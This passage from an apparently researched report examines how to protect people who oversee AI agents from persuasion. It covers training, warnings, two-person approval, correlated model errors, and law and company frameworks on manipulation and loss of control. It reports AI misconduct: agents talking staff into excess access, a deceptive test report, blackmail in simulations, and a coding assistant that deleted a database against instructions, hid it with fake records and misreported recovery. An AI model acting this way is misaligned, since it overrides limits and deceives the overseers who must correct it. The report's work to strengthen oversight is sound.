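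One developer's safeguards don't bind other developers, but human measures have a similar weakness, because a company that trains its own reviewers doesn't help reviewers elsewhere. Trained reviewers can use their skill with many models, while a safeguard in one model protects everyone who uses that model. A company can also protect its staff from badly trained models by controlling which ones they use.

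The number of people involved matters too. Millions of users make everyday approvals, and nobody could train them all well, so better models and automatic limits will probably help them more than training would. Decisions to release a model or change who can access its weights may involve only a few hundred people, and a company can give them time, independent information and colleagues who check their decisions. The claim that human factors matter more than technology is much more convincing for these decisions than for routine approvals.

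### Measures that need both

Many of the promising measures are hard to classify as either technical or human-factors measures. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, has a checklist that marks safeguards against manipulation as technical, organisational or both. It marks human review of AI outputs for manipulative effects as both. One safeguard it marks as technical is presenting outputs in a way that encourages reflection over immediate reaction, but a developer would have to study people to find out whether this worked.

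| Measure | What the software does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings during a conversation | Marks the manipulative passage | Read the warning and reconsider the advice |
| Arguments on both sides | Adds the case against the recommendation | Weigh it and look for what is missing |
| Asking for the user's view first | Holds back the agent's recommendation | Form a view with some care |
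| Slower, shorter replies | Enforces the limits | Use the extra time to think |
| Limited permissions | Blocks actions that are not on the list | Decide what belongs on the list and resist pressure to extend it |

The development of DISARM shows how much human factors matter. An early version had a permanent panel beside the conversation that listed every tactic and hidden aim detected so far. Smith and colleagues tried it with 12 people, who found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it. They did notice the small tags under the replies, which contained less information. The researchers removed the panel, kept a single compulsory interruption because people stop noticing repeated warnings, and made most of the detail optional.

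Smith and colleagues also worry that their interface could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people enough to keep them talking to a manipulative system they would do better to leave. For an overseer, leaving might mean suspending the agent and explaining the lost work to a manager. Software can provide a safe way to stop the agent, but the overseer also needs the authority to use it and an employer who won't punish false alarms.

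## Training people and designing their decisions

The authority to stop an agent helps only if the overseer sees a reason to use it. An organisation can try to make each overseer harder to sway, through training and warnings, or it can arrange decisions so that swaying one person achieves little. Other industries have tried both for decades, mostly to prevent fraud and honest mistakes. Their experience suggests that arranging decisions works better, though by less than simple arithmetic would predict.

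### What phishing training achieved

The EU's AI Act requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems. The closest thing to a long-running test of such training is the effort to teach employees not to click links in fraudulent emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a field trial by Ho, Mirian and colleagues published in 2025, analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation.

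The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups of nearly 4,000 people each. Every employee got one fake email a month, from a set of ten. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and it covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for. In the control group, a click led to an ordinary error page.

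On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Employees who had just taken the mandatory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

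A 1.7-point reduction gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one click. If an email fools 10% of the people who get it, sending it to 50 employees has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one click. If training cuts the rate to 8.3%, the chance is still 98.7%.

Part of the explanation is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees who didn't click that month got no training. Those who completed the interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish optional exercises may be more careful anyway. The trial is strong evidence against training as employers usually deliver it, and weaker evidence against training that people take seriously. However, the annual course, which was compulsory and included quizzes, made no visible difference either.

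Training people to resist persuasive AI is in one respect harder than training them to resist phishing. Phishing emails often have flaws that people can learn to spot, such as an odd sender address. An agent that asks for too much access uses the normal channel and may give true reasons. Walsh reports that the BCG researchers want companies to teach employees to recognise an AI model's persuasive tactics, but an honest argument for granting the wrong cloud role may not use any.

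*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need practice with AI failures as well as facts about them. It draws on psychologist William McGuire's 1961 inoculation theory, according to which people who meet a weakened form of a misleading argument become more resistant to stronger ones. An employer could apply this by mixing excessive test requests in with an agent's real ones and telling reviewers immediately when they approve a test request. Even if reviewers learned little from this, the employer would find out how many excessive requests get through, which most organisations don't currently know.

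### Warnings and labels

Warnings close to the moment of persuasion have a better record than training. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that tried to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (with a plausible range of 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. Telling people which way the model would argue added no detectable benefit.

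A label that only identifies the adviser as an AI has much less effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy.

| What people saw | Average change in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

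The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% knew without it, and overseers usually know too.

The notice that worked quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Although a company could write such a notice about a sales chatbot, nobody could write one about a misaligned system whose aim its developers hadn't discovered. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand used is more practical because its writer doesn't have to know the system's aim. But participants saw it for only one conversation, and a reviewer who saw it above every request for a year would probably stop reading it.

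Warnings have also failed against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warned some of them that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who were warned trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, but they stayed about as sure they were right and about as unwilling to make amends.

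The study could have missed a small benefit, since its results are compatible with an effect of up to 0.2 standard deviations. That is not far below the 0.25 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found for disclosing the chatbot's aim. But flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warning did not make people feel any less understood by the chatbot. A reviewer whose agent praises their checks as thorough is in a similar position.

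Timing may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, promoted particular brands or slipped in things they hadn't asked for. Without any help, participants followed 71.7% of its slanted recommendations. Alerts that appeared when the software detected manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand made no significant difference, and neither did alerts that required a written reply, although compliance with those was somewhat lower, at 63%. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the less successful versions are useless.

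Most participants never flagged a manipulative message, even though the simple alerts changed what people did. Naming a manipulative tactic and resisting it may be different skills. If so, a quiz at the end of a training course would be a poor measure of whether the course had worked.

Smith and colleagues' DISARM interface, which marked manipulative passages as they appeared, did better still, but it had access to the chatbot's own plans. A good warning might more realistically halve the chance of a bad decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions, reducing *p* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 lowers the chance of at least one failure from 63% to 39%. This is a worthwhile reduction, but it still leaves a lot of risk with each person who can approve something alone.

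### Two approvers and a shared cause

Banks and armed forces have long required more than one person to make their most dangerous decisions. Under two-person approval, both people must agree before an action goes ahead. Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone, as when one employee enters a payment and another releases it. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid huge losses. He could hide them because he also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades.

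A second approver appears to reduce the risk enormously. Suppose each approver gets one decision in 10,000 badly wrong. Over 10,000 decisions, one approver has a 63% chance of at least one failure, by the same formula as before. If two people must agree and their mistakes are fully independent, the chance that both get the same decision wrong is *p*², or 1 in 100 million, and the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 decisions falls to about 0.01%.

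Mistakes are seldom fully independent, however. Let β be the share of each approver's failures that have a cause in common with the other's. The chance that both fail on a given decision is then approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With β at 10%, the first term is 1 in 100,000, and the second is less than 1 in 100 million. Almost all of the remaining risk therefore comes from the shared cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 decisions |
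|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 63% |

A third approver would barely improve on 9.5% if the same cause affected them. Cutting the common causes from 10% of failures to 1% would reduce the risk almost tenfold without adding an approver.

The figure of 0.01% is also too low, because *p* depends on how often agents make bad requests as well as on the approvers' own errors, and both approvers receive the same bad request. Suppose that 1% of requests are bad and each approver independently lets through 1% of those. Each person still fails once in 10,000 decisions, but the chance that both approve a bad request is 1 in a million per decision, or 1% over 10,000 decisions.

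A second approver would help even less if both were careless. Anthropic's paid testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. If bad requests were rare enough that the risk with one such approver was still the original 63%, adding another who was just as careless would reduce it only to 58%.

### How double checks work in practice

Hospitals have tried something similar on a large scale by having two nurses check high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which a single check left 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines and a double check left 2.12. The second check therefore removed only about 29% of the errors left by the first. Even this benefit is uncertain, as *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to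 say whether double-checking lowers error rates at all.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, gives some of the reasons. Nurses get interrupted, have too much to do, or can't find a colleague. The second check often isn't independent, because the first nurse reads out the dose and the other confirms it. The form has two signatures whether or not the checks were independent. Sharing responsibility can also lead each person to rely on the other.

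An engineer could easily read an AI agent's request less closely after seeing that a colleague has already approved it. Hiding the first decision until the second person has made theirs would remove that cue with almost no extra effort.

Routine can make people careless even with nuclear weapons. In August 2007, American air force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber and flew them across the country. Several people in succession had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody realised they were missing for about a day and a half.

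Aviation has worked on a related problem, in which a second person notices a danger but fails to prevent it. Before the collision at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people, a flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway. The captain dismissed the question and continued the take-off. Airlines later introduced crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges and junior crew to persist with them. The training has improved attitudes and behaviour in the cockpit, but its effect on accidents is hard to isolate because they are rare and flying has become safer for many other reasons.

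This training differs from a web page about phishing in ways that probably matter. Crews practise together in simulators, get immediate feedback, and repeat the exercise throughout their careers. They also practise what to do when they have doubts, which is a more modest goal than making people immune to persuasion. A team that oversees AI agents could rehearse a situation in which a junior engineer objects to a release that a senior colleague supports and the model recommends.

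### Separate channels, rotation and reporting

Companies often confirm a supplier's new bank details by calling a number they already have, because the number in the email may belong to a fraudster. Checking through a separate channel also works well for AI oversight. When an agent requests a broad cloud role, the employee can look up the role in the vendor's list of permissions instead of asking the agent to justify it. The agent's persuasive skill matters much less because the check doesn't depend on anything it writes. But this only works for questions of fact, and only if the employee knows where to look. It doesn't help someone decide which failures to count in a safety test, because that is a matter of judgment.

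Rotating staff protects against influence that builds up slowly. Many banks make employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off, because some frauds need daily attention and are discovered when somebody else does the work. An overseer who worked with the same agent for months could develop habits or attachments that a replacement wouldn't share. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, attachment to chatbots grew over four weeks.

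Rotation also lets a company compare what successive reviewers approve. But a newcomer knows less about the system and may learn about it from the agent. There is no good evidence yet on whether rotation helps people resist persuasion by AI.

Organisations can also learn from mistakes if people are willing to admit them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, and American regulators generally don't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. UC San Diego Health assured employees that clicking on a fake email would not affect their jobs. An engineer who realises that an agent talked them into granting too much access should be able to say so immediately, while the company can still revoke it. However, none of the analysts in Anthropic's farm trial suspected that somebody had assigned the agent its views, so they would have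 had nothing to report.

### Why sharing an AI model undermines a second opinion

Two reviewers who ask the same model whether a release is safe are not independent, even if they never speak to each other. If each follows the model's advice as often as the farm analysts followed their agent's, both will reach the answer it recommends about 74% of the time (0.86²), compared with 25% if they chose at random.

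Getting second opinions from different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. It is therefore unsafe to assume that newer models will provide better second opinions for one another.

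Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. By the same measure, human panels were worth four to six judges.

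A different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically to make decisions tended to make the same mistakes.

When two AI overseers agree, their agreement alone doesn't show whether they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) addresses this by giving a model a claim and its logical opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Reviewers could use this test by asking a model in one conversation whether the results show that a release is safe, and in another whether they show that it isn't. If the model said yes both times, its answers wouldn't help them judge the release. The test wouldn't catch a model whose answers were consistent but wrong.

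Using the same AI can make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help while making their diagnoses were right 76% of the time, compared with 68% without it. Their remaining errors were also more varied, so a majority vote helped more, raising accuracy to 83% with AI and 71% without. People who work separately can still make the same mistakes because, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes, they tend to rely on similar information, but an accurate aid can correct many of those mistakes.

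Whether a shared model makes people more or less independent depends on its errors and how readily people adopt them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) treats both as necessary for a model's biases to spread to a crowd. A misaligned system may be accurate except where its aim conflicts with its overseers', so at least one reviewer of a serious decision should work from the raw logs, without the model's summary.

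### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that make people stop and think before they accept a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt people who might otherwise act on their first impression. Another example is withholding an AI's recommendation until the user has given a view.

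*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its recommendations did. But people liked the forcing functions less, and mostly those who enjoy thinking hard benefited from them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

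A stricter approach never shows the person the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Beyond AI advice*, using data from ten earlier studies on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. A person and an AI system judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person broke the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

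Those results come with a serious problem for oversight. An overseer is there mainly for the cases where the AI is wrong, but the gains came from the 77% of cases where it was right. When the AI was wrong, separate judgments did about 12 points worse than advice. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted their own correct answer kept that answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, perhaps because the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

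The remedy is to withhold permission from the agent when the first reviewer objects, until somebody has investigated the objection. A majority vote makes sense for a diagnosis that needs an answer, but a request for permission can wait. This rule keeps the independent judgment without letting a tiebreaker outvote the one person who saw the problem.

The 80% figure also seems to conflict with the farm trial, in which 60% of the analysts who had stated a view gave it up when the agent disagreed. This may be because the advice in Berger and colleagues' main datasets was only an answer, sometimes with a confidence level, whereas the farm agent could argue. If so, writing down a view first may protect people better from an AI's answers than from its arguments. Even so, *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that recording people's initial judgments, and when they saw the advice,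 makes it possible to tell errors they copied from the AI from errors they would have made anyway.

It also describes the drawback of delaying advice, since early advice can supply knowledge the person lacks. An engineer who must first commit to an answer about an unfamiliar system may only be writing down a guess.

### What the extra checks cost

A second approver who spent two minutes on each of 10,000 requests would need about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work. In practice, approval fatigue would set in for both people, they would spend less time on later requests, and the second signature would become a formality, as it has for some nurses. Separate judgments also take a lot of work. In Berger and colleagues' data, disagreements between the first person and the AI required a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

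More checks also block more good advice. The earlier example had 1,000 recommendations, ten of them bad, and a sceptical overseer who caught five of the bad ones but wrongly refused 5% of the good ones. If a second, equally sceptical overseer also had to approve each recommendation, and the two judged independently, they would catch two or three more bad ones on average. But wrong refusals would almost double, from about 50 to 97. The first overseer wrongly refused about ten good recommendations for every bad one caught, while the second would wrongly refuse about 19 for each additional bad one caught.

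Two-person approval therefore makes sense only after a company has reduced the number of dangerous decisions. In the earlier example, limits on permissions left 100 such decisions and about a 1% chance of at least one failure. A second approver would reduce that chance to about 0.1%, even if 10% of the two approvers' failures had a common cause. Spending two minutes on each decision would take the second approver only a few hours in total, so they could spend much longer on each one.

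Finding the common causes in advance is harder. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt a method from safety-critical industries that maps who controls what and what information each controller relies on. The method is designed to find failures that can happen even when every part works as designed, though its value for much more capable AI is unproven. A map of a release decision might show that the evaluator, the security team and the manager all depend on one AI-written summary. The company could then give one of them the raw test results before adding a fourth approver.

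## What laws and company safety rules require

Giving one reviewer the raw test results takes little effort, but few laws require a company to do it. Laws and published company policies cover manipulation by AI, but mostly of people outside the company that built it, such as consumers and voters. They usually treat loss of human control as a separate risk and define it by what a model might do without permission. An AI system that persuades an employee to give it permission may therefore fit neither category.

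### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if the technique also causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It has covered companies of every size since February 2025, and breaking it carries the Act's largest fines.

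The ban covers techniques with a manipulative effect as well as those with a manipulative aim. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. This matters for misaligned AI, because its developers did not intend its aim.

The ban would still miss most of the influence that could weaken oversight. Even if the agent in Anthropic's cloud account had lied about the administrator role, a regulator would struggle to show significant harm once the company had revoked the role. If the agent had given only true and relevant reasons, it would probably not have used a banned technique.

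The Act also exempts most research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. It therefore does little to protect evaluators if a new model misleads them during internal testing, even though their reports may determine whether the model is released to the public.

### The duty to oversee high-risk systems

Article 14 protects oversight more directly by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, reject their output and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

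These duties concern people as well as models, but knowing about automation bias doesn't always prevent it, and security training has done little to stop employees clicking on phishing links. The strictest rule in Article 14 relies on separate checks rather than awareness. At least two qualified people must usually each verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks a face out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't require this for any other kind of high-risk system.

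The high-risk category covers AI built into certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It would not normally cover a coding agent that asks for a cloud role or a model that helps a developer's staff test its successor.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and August 2028 for regulated products. On that timetable, the duty to oversee would start nearly three years after the ban on manipulation.

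### Manipulation and loss of control in the law

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the code with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the code lists harmful manipulation. SB 53 instead lists murder, assault, extortion and theft by an AI system acting autonomously. Extortion could include blackmail like that in the 2025 office simulations.

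The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. A manager who decides whether to release a model could count as a high-stakes decision-maker, though the drafters probably had politicians and officials in mind. Under the code, companies should also let staff challenge decisions about risk, as airlines train junior crew to do.

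SB 53 has no category for manipulation, but it deals more explicitly with deception of a developer's own staff. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, including cases where a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's false report to a fictional project lead would therefore not have qualified. A similar report about a real experiment might qualify if the stakes were high enough, but honest persuasion would not.

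A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bring loss of control into federal law. Its definition includes an AI system that alters safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope or subverts oversight (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk*). Authorisation is a weak test for persuasive AI, because if an agent persuades an administrator to relax a constraint, the change has been authorised. The definition would cover this case only if persuading the administrator counts as subverting oversight.

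Another federal proposal, a discussion draft described by the compliance company Captain Compliance, would require developers to manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and would temporarily override some state AI rules. This could weaken protection for developers' staff if it displaced California's rule on reporting deception without providing an equivalent. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

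In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, but it is only a proposal. To protect overseers from persuasion, it would need to address whether they can judge independently, as well as whether they have the final say.

### How three companies classify manipulation

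Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives harmful manipulation its own "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. The company calls the level exploratory and doesn't quantify "substantially", so someone has to judge whether the change measured in a test is large enough.

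Google classifies this risk as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to manipulate others. When the company added the category in September 2025, a representative said its new tests involved human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind measures how much a model changes people's behaviour and attitudes by comparing people who talk to it with people who get no AI.

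Google DeepMind has continued this testing. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes harmful manipulation among its risk areas. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation, with a section on independent external testing, but assesses loss of control in a different chapter.

The misuse classification also determines whom the safeguards protect. If a model reaches the manipulation level, Google must show that the safeguards are adequate before releasing the model outside the company, but not before its own staff use it. The framework recommends against costly security measures for such models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning fits propaganda better than a model's request for access, which an employee can approve in seconds.

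A different threshold in the framework does cover internal use. It applies when a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk work inside the company. The definition of stealth includes circumventing "basic oversight mechanisms", which could cover persuading a supervisor. But a model can also persuade a supervisor openly, without stealth. The suggested safeguards are monitoring, auditing, limits on the model's resources and further training of the model, none of which prepares the supervisor for persuasion.

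OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of four main risk categories and had a scale for rating it. The company removed the category in April 2025 and said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures mostly protect the public and restrain customers who misuse the models. Only the rules for model behaviour would protect an OpenAI evaluator testing an unreleased model, and only if the model follows them.

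OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. The document appeared in May 2026, about ten weeks before EU enforcement was due to begin (Marchetti, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

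The newer document sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, which may become visible only when many accounts act together, but it starts too late to protect the decision to release the model.

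The company's tiers for loss of control are more relevant to staff. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, for example by inserting hidden software flaws that survive expert review. The tiers don't mention persuading experts to accept flaws they have noticed.

According to Anthropic's December 2025 announcement, its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control. Manipulation isn't on that list, although sabotage could include misleading the company's staff. It is also missing from the four catastrophic risks in Anthropic's later proposals for regulation, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic ran both the farm trial and the experiment on dangerous commands, but publishing research doesn't commit it to act on the results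 before a release.

### Who protects the staff, and who checks

The main rules and frameworks contain some measures for people, though few of them were designed with persuasion by AI in mind.

| Rule or framework | Measures for people | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competent, trained overseers with authority, for high-risk systems | National authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models |
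| EU code of practice | A workplace where staff can challenge decisions about risk | The Commission, and usually independent evaluators |
| SB 53 | Protection for whistleblowers | California's attorney general |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Background checks and limits on access | Internal bodies, with outside experts where the company sees a need |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Approval by several people for access to unreleased model weights | An internal advisory group, with outside experts where appropriate |
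| Anthropic's compliance framework | None in the announcement's summary | California and EU regulators, where their laws apply |

Background checks look for employees who might steal or sabotage something, so a loyal engineer whom a model has persuaded would pass them. OpenAI's rule for model weights is more useful, because a model would have to persuade more than one person.

Whistleblower protection helps employees who have noticed a problem and whose manager won't listen, so it might help when a model has influenced a manager but not the manager's staff.

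The companies leave most judgments about their own models to internal bodies. A member of the research organisation GovAI criticises this in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). They welcome several of Google's changes, including stronger protection against insiders, but say the framework doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. They also find Google's threshold for undermining human control notably vague, and add that Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

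Outside review would help most against persuasion if the reviewers had access to the logs and the authority to publish a disagreement.

### A scale of warning levels

In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to detect preparations for an attack, such as troop movements. Analysts first list the signs they would expect to see, then look for evidence of them.

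In their report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven signs of a possible loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and a gradual loss of alignment. Manipulation explicitly includes influencing human operators to gain access or escape security controls, so it covers a developer's own staff. They also propose six levels of severity.

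| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
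| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level applies now, and one of their examples shows how hard it would be to decide. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and falsely told people that they couldn't restore the data, which delayed the recovery. As an isolated incident, this would be Level 2. But they find deception, self-preservation and scheming in the case. Two such signs in one system would make it Level 3, and three in a single case, along with concealment and harm, are among the criteria for Level 4.

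A scale based on known incidents is also likely to understate manipulation, because people often fail to notice when it succeeds.

The scale could still be useful if organisations decided in advance what to do at each level. For example, a company might suspend an agent's access whenever the agent misled an operator about its permissions, and let only an outside team restore access. The person on duty would then have less to decide while the agent was offering explanations. But the scale is only a proposal and doesn't require anyone to report an incident, set a level or act on one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave specific safeguards to later publications.

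### Careful developers and the rest

One objection to all these rules is that they bind the developers who are already careful. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, found no public safety framework for three of the companies it compared. SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and anyone can modify an open-weight model without publishing a policy.

In the earlier example of five careful developers and one careless one, the chance of at least one serious oversight failure in a year was 14.4%. A rule that halved the risk at each of the five careful developers would lower that chance to 12.2%, while one that halved the risk at the careless developer alone would lower it to 9.7%.

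When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is safe enough, it may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already available. If they are, its own release probably adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company followed it, the least careful one could lower the standard for all. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones.

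The objection is much weaker against law than against voluntary policies. Meta declined to sign the EU code, but METR points out that companies that don't sign must still show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Article 5 applies to small developers too, though authorities would have to detect the manipulation and prove the harm. Rules for large developers also cover many of the decisions that could do the most damage, because those companies hold the most capable models and their weights.

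For everyday approvals, the organisation that uses an agent may be better able to protect its staff than the company that built the model. It can require two people to approve administrator access, whichever model the agent runs on. That rule holds even if the model's developer is careless, but the organisation's own managers can still drop it, perhaps persuaded by an agent's account of how much time it wastes.
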